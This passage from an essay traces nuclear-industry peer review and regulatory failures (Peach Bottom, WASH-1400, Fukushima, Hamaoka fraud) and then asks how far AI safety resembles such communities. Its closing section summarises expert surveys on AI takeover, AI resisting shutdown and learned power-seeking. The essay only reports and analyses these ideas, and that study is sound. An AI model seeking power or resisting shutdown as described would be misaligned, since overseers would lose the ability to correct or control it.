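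INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president read out every site's grade to the chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of plants had a 1, and INPO congratulated them by name at dinner in front of the whole conference. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies sometimes lent staff to the poor performer.

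Poor grades cost operators money as well as embarrassing them. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It charges less for sites with good grades, and its board would probably drop a company that left INPO. Until about 2010, the insurer could look at the ratings but not take copies. It now receives the evaluation reports, according to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

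Sharing incident reports most directly addresses what went wrong after Davis-Besse. Members must report the most urgent events to INPO within six working days and routine ones within 90. INPO's staff look for events that could happen elsewhere and send out reports at four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two levels, and inspectors later check whether they have. Plant staff can also compare their reactors with others. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) gives the example of Oconee, in South Carolina, which can compare its three units with one another and with the whole industry.

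### Peach Bottom

The best test of whether peer pressure worked came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. The record is unusually full because J. H. Austin, the president of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC a confidential letter from Zack Pate, INPO's president, listing his warnings to the company (Austin 1988).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
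| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and told the company's two top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate then wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low" |
| April 1986 | Pate complained privately that crews had no training on similar events at other plants before they mishandled control rods in March |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticised managers as defensive and ineffective |
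| October 1986 | INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC shut the plant after reports of operators asleep on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO put the grade back to 5 |
| January 1988 | Pate wrote to the company's board, calling for changes at the top |

The company's own interviews suggested that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive in the months before the shutdown. Some had played video games or thrown paper balls. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

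Executives kept blaming the plant and defending head office. When INPO asked to see the interview notes, the chief operating officer resisted until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Austin told the NRC that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues", and resigned five days later. The chairman, Lee Everett, retired in April. That August the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 operators up to $1,000 each, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by TMI-Alert, a local watchdog group. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

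*Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as proof of INPO's power and says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. But according to Pate's own chronology, INPO had warned the company privately for more than two years, and the plant kept running even after INPO gave it the worst possible grade. INPO had raised that grade five months before the shutdown. The NRC had done no better, since one of its inspectors saw an operator dozing in 1985 and the agency charged no violation. But the NRC's order to close the plant cost the company about $5 million a month in replacement electricity, and that made the board listen. INPO then told the directors that their own executives were the problem, which they might have dismissed as meddling if it had come from a government agency.

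### What improved?

American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1980. One measure of reliability is the capacity factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it could produce by running at full power all year. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but a plant that keeps breaking down needs its safety systems more often.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity factor | 56% in 1980 | 91% in 2010 |
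| Unplanned automatic shutdowns in about a year of running | About 7 per reactor in 1980 | About 1 in 1990 |
| Events that the NRC judged significant | About 0.9 per reactor in 1989 | Fewer than 0.1 by the late 1990s |
| Rate of radiation accidents | Level of the 1980s | About a sixth of that by 2010 |

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported similar capacity figures and gave much of the credit to INPO. INPO says that at the end of 2024 the typical plant could run 93% of the time. It also reports that unplanned shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, partly because of faults in feedwater systems. It says an industry plan to halve serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

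The measures improved at different times. Unplanned shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, while the average capacity factor rose only to 66% by 1990 and then to 88% by 2000. Any explanation has to account for both periods.

### Other explanations

The NRC also changed around the time INPO was founded. After the accident it ordered hundreds of modifications, stationed inspectors at every site and graded plants itself. Both organisations covered every American reactor from about 1980, so nobody can measure their effects separately. Some evidence counts against giving the NRC most of the credit. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, found 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 plants, though the NRC had declared some of the issues resolved as early as 1978. POGO blamed the agency for leaving the industry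 to regulate itself.

Weak plants also closed, which would raise the average capacity factor even if no surviving plant improved. Nine of about 112 reactors shut permanently in the 1990s. Even if all nine had produced nothing in 1990, excluding them would have raised that year's average only from 66% to about 72%, assuming reactors of equal size. The average actually rose 22 points over the decade, so closures explain at most about a quarter of the increase.

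Some of the fall in unplanned shutdowns would have come anyway, because many American reactors were only a few years old in 1980 and new plants have more faults. Japanese reactors already had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1980s, though their operators didn't belong to anything like INPO. American companies may partly have been catching up with what good operators elsewhere already did.

Market restructuring explains some of the later improvement. From the late 1990s, many states stopped setting the price of electricity from power stations, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare changes at these reactors with changes over the same years at the others. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold,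 and they generated more electricity, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, is more cautious and says that safety did not get worse and may have improved. She suggests that the new owners had a reason to prevent incidents because they lost money whenever one stopped a reactor.

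Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO, so INPO cannot explain the difference between them. But the sales came too late to explain the fall in shutdowns during the 1980s. Pressure from INPO and the NRC together most likely caused that fall, with some help from the reactors' growing maturity. How much INPO contributed is unknown.

### What the public may not see

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports, and it removes the plant's name from lessons it sends to the whole industry. It argues that staff will speak frankly to inspectors only if nobody can use their words against them, and that members would share less information if outsiders misused the reports. This argument is serious because a manager who expects an inspector's notes to be used in a lawsuit will say as little as possible, and other operators can't learn from a near miss that a plant hides.

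American courts have largely accepted that reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can be kept confidential. In the 1980s the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the reports on plant events that INPO had given it. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and did not normally release to the public.

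INPO's secrecy put people near Peach Bottom at a disadvantage. They could read the NRC's criticisms, but INPO knew in 1985 that the plant was among the worst in the country and had no duty to tell them. In September 1988, after months of requests, Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files on their investigations. The company appealed. When deciding whether a reactor was safe to restart, Casey therefore had less information than Philadelphia Electric's competitors did.

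Secrecy also makes INPO's success harder to check. If the grades were public, a researcher could test whether plants with a 4 had more accidents and breakdowns over the next few years than plants with a 1. Instead, outsiders have to rely on industry-wide averages and INPO's own account. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which monitors nuclear safety, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. INPO's defenders can't cite public grades in reply. Publishing each grade after ten years would probably not make plant managers much less candid, since most of them would have moved on by then.

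Companies have to report many events to the NRC, which publishes them. INPO meets the NRC regularly and says it will make sure the NRC learns of any rule breach that a company fails to report. So the secrecy covers peers' opinions of a plant much more than its failures. Hiding opinions is easier to defend than hiding accidents, but the governor needed those opinions.

If one bad plant can turn the public against every plant, competing operators have a reason to fix its problems but also to keep quiet about them.

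### The international version

Operators in other countries learned the same lesson from the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which almost every company with a commercial reactor has joined. WANO sends teams of foreign operators to inspect plants and circulates reports of incidents.

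INPO runs the association's Atlanta centre, one of its four regional offices. The centre's members include operators in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Teams of 18 to 25 people carry out the association's reviews. Midway between reviews, INPO makes a smaller visit to each American plant. Since 2021 the basic team for that visit has had about four people, with more for plants that raise concern. Monthly data from each plant have replaced some of the inspectors' work on site.

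The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) copied the methods of the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) more easily than it could reproduce the conditions that supported them. WANO's members answer to many governments, so no single regulator can shut down badly run plants in all their countries, and they do not share an insurer. American export rules have also reduced what INPO can send abroad. The Japanese operator at Fukushima was a WANO member, yet a weak safety culture there contributed to the 2011 disaster, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

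### What made closeness work

American operators knew that they could lose their own licences because of another company's accident, and their insurance also tied them together. They therefore had a financial reason to want to know about each other's problems. A chief executive who ignored a rival's poor grade in INPO's private meetings stood to lose money, even though friends in a small field might prefer to spare each other's feelings.

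Incident reports also gave operators evidence to learn from, besides one another's opinions. American reactors had several hundred unplanned shutdowns in 1980, and engineers could usually find the cause of each within days. In Kevin Zollman's simulation, closely connected groups solve easy problems fastest, and running a reactor was mostly an easy problem in that sense. Close ties would help much less with accidents so rare that no operator had seen one.

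But a plant could receive a warning and ignore it. In 1988, after leaks at other plants, the NRC warned operators about corrosion from acid in leaking cooling water. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that such corrosion had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the water. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes the damage as more or less the first of its kind, but adds that experts should have looked beyond identical parts for lessons. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for such leaks.

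Peer pressure therefore needed a regulator that could close a plant when its managers ignored their peers. The NRC did this at Peach Bottom. At Davis-Besse, its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of 2001, but then let the owner run it until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that concern for the company's costs influenced the delay.

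## How did nuclear experts come to underrate severe accidents?

A 1954 law required the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to make sure the reactors were safe. The AEC also paid for most safety research, so nearly every American who could competently question a reactor's design worked for the AEC, a laboratory that depended on its money, or a company that built reactors. These experts had very few accidents to study and judged the danger mostly by calculation.

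### The emergency cooling hearings

If a large pipe in a reactor breaks, the cooling water escapes within seconds, and emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the fuel overheats. Nobody had tested this on a full-size reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on computer programs that predicted it would work. In late 1970, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested it on a small mock-up. Nearly all the emergency water flowed out through the break without cooling the heaters that stood in for the fuel. The AEC replied that the mock-up was too unlike a real reactor to prove much. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that accepted a design if the programs predicted that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C).

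Citizens' groups objected, and the AEC held a public hearing that ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups. The members of the hearing board were AEC employees. The alliance got its technical advice from the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Daniel Ford, a young economist, worked with Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT.

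Ford and Kendall had no laboratory, so they read the AEC's own research reports, visited its researchers and questioned its witnesses. Ford (2019), in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, writes that the outsiders were "quite surprised" to find that researchers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in Idaho thought much as they did. Several of these researchers, including Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge, testified that they doubted the programs' predictions. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge and had helped invent the most common type of reactor, had already told the AEC's chairman in a letter of his "basic distrust" of elaborate calculations that no full-scale experiment had checked.

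The safety researchers answered to the part of the AEC that developed reactors. Articles in *Science* alleged that this division had diverted safety money to its favourite project, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. They also alleged that it had forbidden safety researchers to talk directly to the regulatory staff. A network map of the AEC and its contractors would have shown many connections, yet the researchers' doubts had little effect on the AEC's rules until outsiders could question the researchers in public.

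In 1973 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader sued to stop plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim rules. His complaint accused the AEC of ignoring both its advisory committee on reactor safety and the heads of its own cooling research (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973).

That December the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and required more cautious calculations. From 1978, engineers in Idaho simulated pipe breaks in a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed much cooler than those calculations predicted. Ford and Kendall had been right that the AEC lacked evidence, but emergency cooling worked better than they had feared. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman, had told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory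 work to the new NRC.

### Multiplying small chances

Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Analysts trace the chains of failures that could cause it and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years. It needs power to pump cooling water, so it has two diesel generators, and a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam if both generators fail. Suppose each of the three fails once in every 100 attempts to use it. An event tree starts with the loss of the grid and follows each possibility forward:

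| First generator | Second generator | Steam pump | Result | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | About once in 10 years |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | Safe | About once in 1,000 years |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Safe | About once in 100,000 years |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fuel melts | Once in 10 million years |

The last figure comes from multiplying 1/10 by 1/100 three times. If it is right, operators would see both generators fail about 100 times for every meltdown, so they would have plenty of warnings to learn from.

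But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and swamps both generators and the pump, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The fuel then melts about once in 1,000 years, 10,000 times as often as in the table. A third generator in the same basement would make the calculated risk 100 times smaller but barely reduce the real risk.

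### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC began the first such assessment of nuclear power plants, known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine of the AEC's staff. According to a history by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the project took three years and $3 million, and some AEC officials wanted it to prove that reactors were safe. Others were nervous about the project. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC's Stephen Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

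Rasmussen's team estimated that each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt. Most people learned of the results from the summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which compared reactors with other dangers. The summary put the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite.

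That comparison counted only people who died soon after the accident. The team's worst case had about 3,300 early deaths and some 45,000 cancer deaths over the next few decades. Reviewers of the draft had asked for the comparison's figures to be labeled "early fatalities", but the team didn't do so.

Gruss (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, reported that two critics, Kendall and a colleague, put the risk for the early 1980s more than 400 times higher than the draft did. Their estimate covered harm as well as the chance of a meltdown, but if meltdowns alone had been 400 times as likely, the roughly 70 American reactors of that time would have had more than one a year.

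### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. Its seven members included critics and defenders of the study. In September 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely. The reviewers could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study team had greatly understated its uncertainty.

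One reason was the Reactor Safety Study's treatment of common causes, single events that disable several supposedly independent safety systems at once. A fire among electrical cables did this in March 1975 at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama. Fire did not appear in the study as an important cause of accidents. The team added a calculation about Browns Ferry, but it was a poor one. The last four valves for keeping the pressure down had failed after five and a half hours. The team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves worked by compressed air and had used up their supply. By the same reasoning, Lewis and colleagues wrote, a car that had just travelled 250 miles on one full tank would have a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

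Lewis's group also found that a large share of the people competent to review the study worked for the reactor industry, where there were "surely some inhibitions". The scientists who estimated deaths from radiation had done honest work, but they represented too narrow a range of opinion, so they gave too narrow a range of uncertainty. For delayed cancers, Lewis's group thought the upper limit should be about five times the team's estimate, and certainly no more than ten times. This is fairly direct evidence that the team's shared outlook affected its numbers.

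Outside criticism had not always helped. Lewis's group complained that in reactor safety a "peer comment" had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Useful objections got lost among the rest, and the NRC's staff became defensive. One company that had sent a careful critique of the draft reported that most of the 45 faults it found were still in the final version.

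In its January 1979 *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report (WASH-1400)*, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the commissioners as also saying that they did not regard the overall estimate of risk as reliable.

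### The warning that the NRC neglected

The cooling hearings had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. But Rasmussen's team noticed what most of its critics had missed, that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the danger because they were so much more common. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had hardly changed its research or its rules in response. Less than seven months after their report, a small leak that the operators misread melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

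The NRC had therefore endorsed the weakest part of the study, the reassuring comparisons, and neglected one of the strongest. Outside critics usefully exposed the flaws in the comparisons, but their success may also have made the rest of the study easier to ignore. NRC officials used probabilistic risk assessment much more after the accident.

Experience since then gives a rough check on the estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, from the utilities' own research institute, called the study's figures "most likely quite pessimistic". The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. There have been three major accidents, which destroyed one core at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three, from a single cause, at Fukushima. If the estimate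 were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about one in twelve. The comparison is loose, because the team studied only two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design, but it gives no support to the institute's view.

### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the grid connection of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's north-east coast. The backup diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them or the electrical panels that distributed their power, and three reactors melted down. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the common causes of failure, which are single events that can disable several safety systems at once.

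The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had several estimates of how high a tsunami might reach there. The ground around the three reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

| Date | Basis | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A tsunami that reached Japan from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 metres |
| 2002 | Past earthquakes near the plant, by an engineering society's method | 5.7 metres |
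| 2008 | An 1896 earthquake, moved south to the sea off Fukushima | 8.4 to 15.7 metres |
| 2008 | A model of a tsunami in the year 869 | About 9 metres |
| 11 March 2011 | What happened | About 14 metres |

Regulations required the Fukushima plant to withstand a tsunami of 5.7 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011) reported that TEPCO disclosed higher figures only after the accident.

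The 15.7 metre estimate was based on a warning from outside the company. In 2002 a government panel under the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki warned that a great tsunami could start anywhere along the undersea trench off north-east Japan, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this warning to estimate the tsunami height at the plant and took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. He decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to leave the plant's defences unchanged in the meantime. One of the engineers later told a court that he had expected the company to go ahead with protective measures.

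### Who objected, and why they lost

Japanese critics call the country's utilities, ministries, regulators and friendly academics the "nuclear village". The economy ministry both promoted nuclear power and housed its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), a double role the AEC had also held. Retired officials took jobs with utilities, and utilities paid for university research. Many members of the engineering society's tsunami committee came from the power industry.

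The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi had warned since 1997 that an earthquake could set off a nuclear disaster. In 2006 he resigned from a panel revising the earthquake rules because he thought the revision was too weak. In 2009 another expert, Yukinobu Okamura, asked at a NISA meeting why TEPCO's safety review had left out the tsunami of 869. NISA let the company deal with the question later. TEPCO looked for sand deposits from that tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture (TEPCO 2011).

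These critics lost because they could not make anyone answer their questions by a deadline. They also did not know of TEPCO's 15.7 metre tsunami estimate. TEPCO presented its estimates to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, and the official in charge of earthquake safety said he had not seen them before. The system favoured TEPCO whenever there was doubt, because the reactors kept running during the years that further study took.

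In 2012 the Japanese parliament's first independent commission of inquiry reported on the Fukushima disaster (NAIIC 2012). Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* describes the commission's ten members, who included a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers and a local resident, and who held 900 hours of hearings. They concluded that the disaster was "manmade" and that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture. They found that regulators had asked the utilities to help draft the reasons for not planning for a long loss of power. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials had told NISA about new precautions for such an emergency, but NISA had not passed them on. The seismologist was Ishibashi, who had been right about the risk, though his membership made the commission less neutral.

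### Cost, doubt and lawsuits

TEPCO offered a simpler explanation. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman calls the 2008 tsunami estimate a trial calculation under severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". Most seismologists had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. Japan's courts have largely accepted this defence. They acquitted three former TEPCO executives, including Muto, of criminal negligence, and the acquittals became final in 2025. In 2022 the Supreme Court found that the state did not owe damages, reasoning that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the real wave, which was much larger and came from a different direction.

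Money was another reason to wait. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. An earthquake in 2007 had shut TEPCO's largest plant, and the company had just made its first annual loss in 28 years.

Doubt and cost are good explanations for the missing sea wall but weaker ones for the lack of cheaper precautions, such as watertight doors for the electrical rooms, or spare batteries and generators on higher ground. These would have helped against a flood of any height, and fear of lawsuits better explains their absence. Residents near several plants were suing to close them, and the utilities worried that if they made a plant safer, opponents would say it had been unsafe before. The commission found that this fear had influenced both the utilities and the regulators. In October 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had worried about lawsuits and public anxiety.

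### Does "village" explain too much?

Two other plants on the same coast show that belonging to the nuclear village did not determine how a company acted. The National Research Council's *Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami and Impacts on Japanese Nuclear Plants* (2014) compares the plants that the tsunami reached. The wave was about as high at Onagawa, further north, as at Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa stood almost 15 metres above the sea and shut down safely. Colleagues credited Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer who had insisted on that height in the 1960s when others thought 12 metres would be enough. At Tokai, to the south, the owner had raised a wall around its seawater pumps after Ibaraki Prefecture published its own tsunami estimate. The wall kept enough pumps dry to keep two of the three generators running.

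Both companies belonged to the same industry association as TEPCO and answered to the same regulator. If the village caused the Fukushima disaster, their plants should have been equally exposed. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further in his English preface and blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and "groupism". Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialised in Japan, objected that if culture is to blame, no one has to take responsibility.

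The finding of capture is more useful if it is limited to NISA's failure to check TEPCO. TEPCO's managers had their own reasons to delay, as managers in most industries would. Under a strong regulator, they would have had to defend the delay to someone who could overrule them. NISA did not ask hard enough questions to learn of the 2008 estimate, so TEPCO's managers alone decided whether the delay was justified. Onagawa and Tokai were safer because particular people there made better decisions, and because Tokai's owner had to deal with an estimate published by outsiders.

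### Reform, and fraud at Hamaoka

Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds* reports that Japan's parliament passed a law in June 2012 to replace NISA and a second safety body. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened that September, outside the economy ministry. Its stricter 2013 standards also apply to old reactors, so every owner had to reapply before restarting. According to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), 15 reactors had restarted by 2026, including one of TEPCO's that January. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 11 were running in August 2026.

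Japan's government now wants the greatest possible use of existing nuclear plants, which puts pressure on its nuclear regulator, the NRA. In 2020 the NRA made reactors at Sendai shut down because their owner had missed a deadline to build an emergency control centre for use in a terrorist attack. In August 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9, the NRA said it would move the same deadline back, so a reactor at Onagawa will not have to close in December. The new rule may be sensible, but its timing is convenient for the industry.

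A worse failure involved Chubu Electric Power, which wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had to tell the NRA how strongly the ground might shake. It claimed to have generated 20 simulated earthquake waves and selected the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found employees had first picked the wave they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average. The lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The selected wave really was the closest to the average of the 20, so even a careful check of those waves could miss the fraud.

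The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a ten-year review of the disaster, describes the attitude behind this as "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. A company that thinks this way may start to see a wrong answer as a problem of presentation. According to The Straits Times' *Japan's top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn*, the lawyers also found that senior managers at Chubu had reprimanded staff for delays, and that the company had failed to act properly on two internal reports of irregularities.

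The NRA had approved Chubu's estimate in September 2023. Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reports that the NRA learned of the possible fraud from a whistleblower in February 2025. It suspended its review that December. The NRA had been separated from the economy ministry, but it still had no data of its own about Hamaoka. In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman resigned and the company withdrew its application, though it plans to apply again. On 6 November the economy ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations after data*.

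## How far does AI safety resemble these communities?

Japan's nuclear regulator had to judge the Hamaoka site from data that the company supplied. Outsiders who want to judge the most advanced AI models are usually in a similar position, so AI safety shares at least one weakness with the older fields. Haas's definition of an epistemic community, however, requires shared values, causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim, and AI safety meets some of these criteria much better than others.

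The resemblance depends on who counts as part of AI safety. The simplest definition includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that this definition does not match how the field's researchers and organisations describe their work. It would also include the ethics researchers whom Roytburg and Miller treated as a separate camp. The critics of 2025 and 2026 usually meant a narrower group, the people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. That group fits Haas's criteria better.

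### Values and recruitment

Many members of the narrower group come from the effective altruism movement or accept longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority. They therefore give great weight to existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

The field also passes this outlook on to newcomers. A student may meet it in a reading group or on the web forum LessWrong, and then ask a career service which job would do the most good. Prize competitions reward newcomers for safety research, and forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive make the work seem urgent. Many then take jobs at AI companies or policy organisations. Cross would count such selection and training as a sign of cohesion. One training programme, MATS, received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier and was nearly as hard to enter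 as Harvard, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, an AI publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

Ethics researchers rank harms differently from safety researchers. Some object that worrying about unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller think the two outlooks complement each other, but a community in Haas's sense needs more than compatible values.

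### What do they believe about the danger?

The best evidence on causal beliefs is a survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best humans. The averages for six of the statements were:

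| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
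| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, one describing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The safety researchers differed most from the others on whether people can keep control of AI and how serious the danger is. They differed much less on whether machines will try to preserve themselves, although that idea is central to many arguments about AI risk.

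The safety column rests on very few people. The survey's occupation percentages fit a total of 86 respondents, eight of them safety researchers. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole.

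Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so their concern could explain their knowledge of the term. Each participant also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A short passage is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics are just uninformed.

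The interviews in Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) show more disagreement inside the field. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked 17 safety experts how they expected AI to develop. Seven accepted, to some degree, the familiar story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven thought the first AI to match humans at nearly all paid mental work would resemble existing language models, and four did not. McLean warns that the sample was not representative. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the theory began, was available, and everyone he approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The interviews are also old for a field that changes this fast.

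One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, described a change in the theory itself. Early writers had imagined a machine that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles. Current systems get most of their ability from vast amounts of training data, so if one of them seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people rather than through instrumental convergence. The warning has stayed the same even though the explanation for it has changed, which makes Haas's withdrawal test hard to apply. Experiments could help show whether the theory has improved or has only been adjusted to preserve the warning. If models learn power-seeking from human writing, removing such writing from the training data should reduce it. If power-seeking comes from pursuing goals, it should return when developers train those models on long tasks.

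### What counts as proof?

The field agrees least about evidence. Nine of McLean's interviewees complained that the field relied too much on long theoretical arguments. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, defended the older work because there had been no highly capable models to experiment on, but he thought that by the time of the interview the best work was all empirical. Changing methods when better evidence becomes available is good practice, but the field has had little time to agree on what a good experiment looks like.

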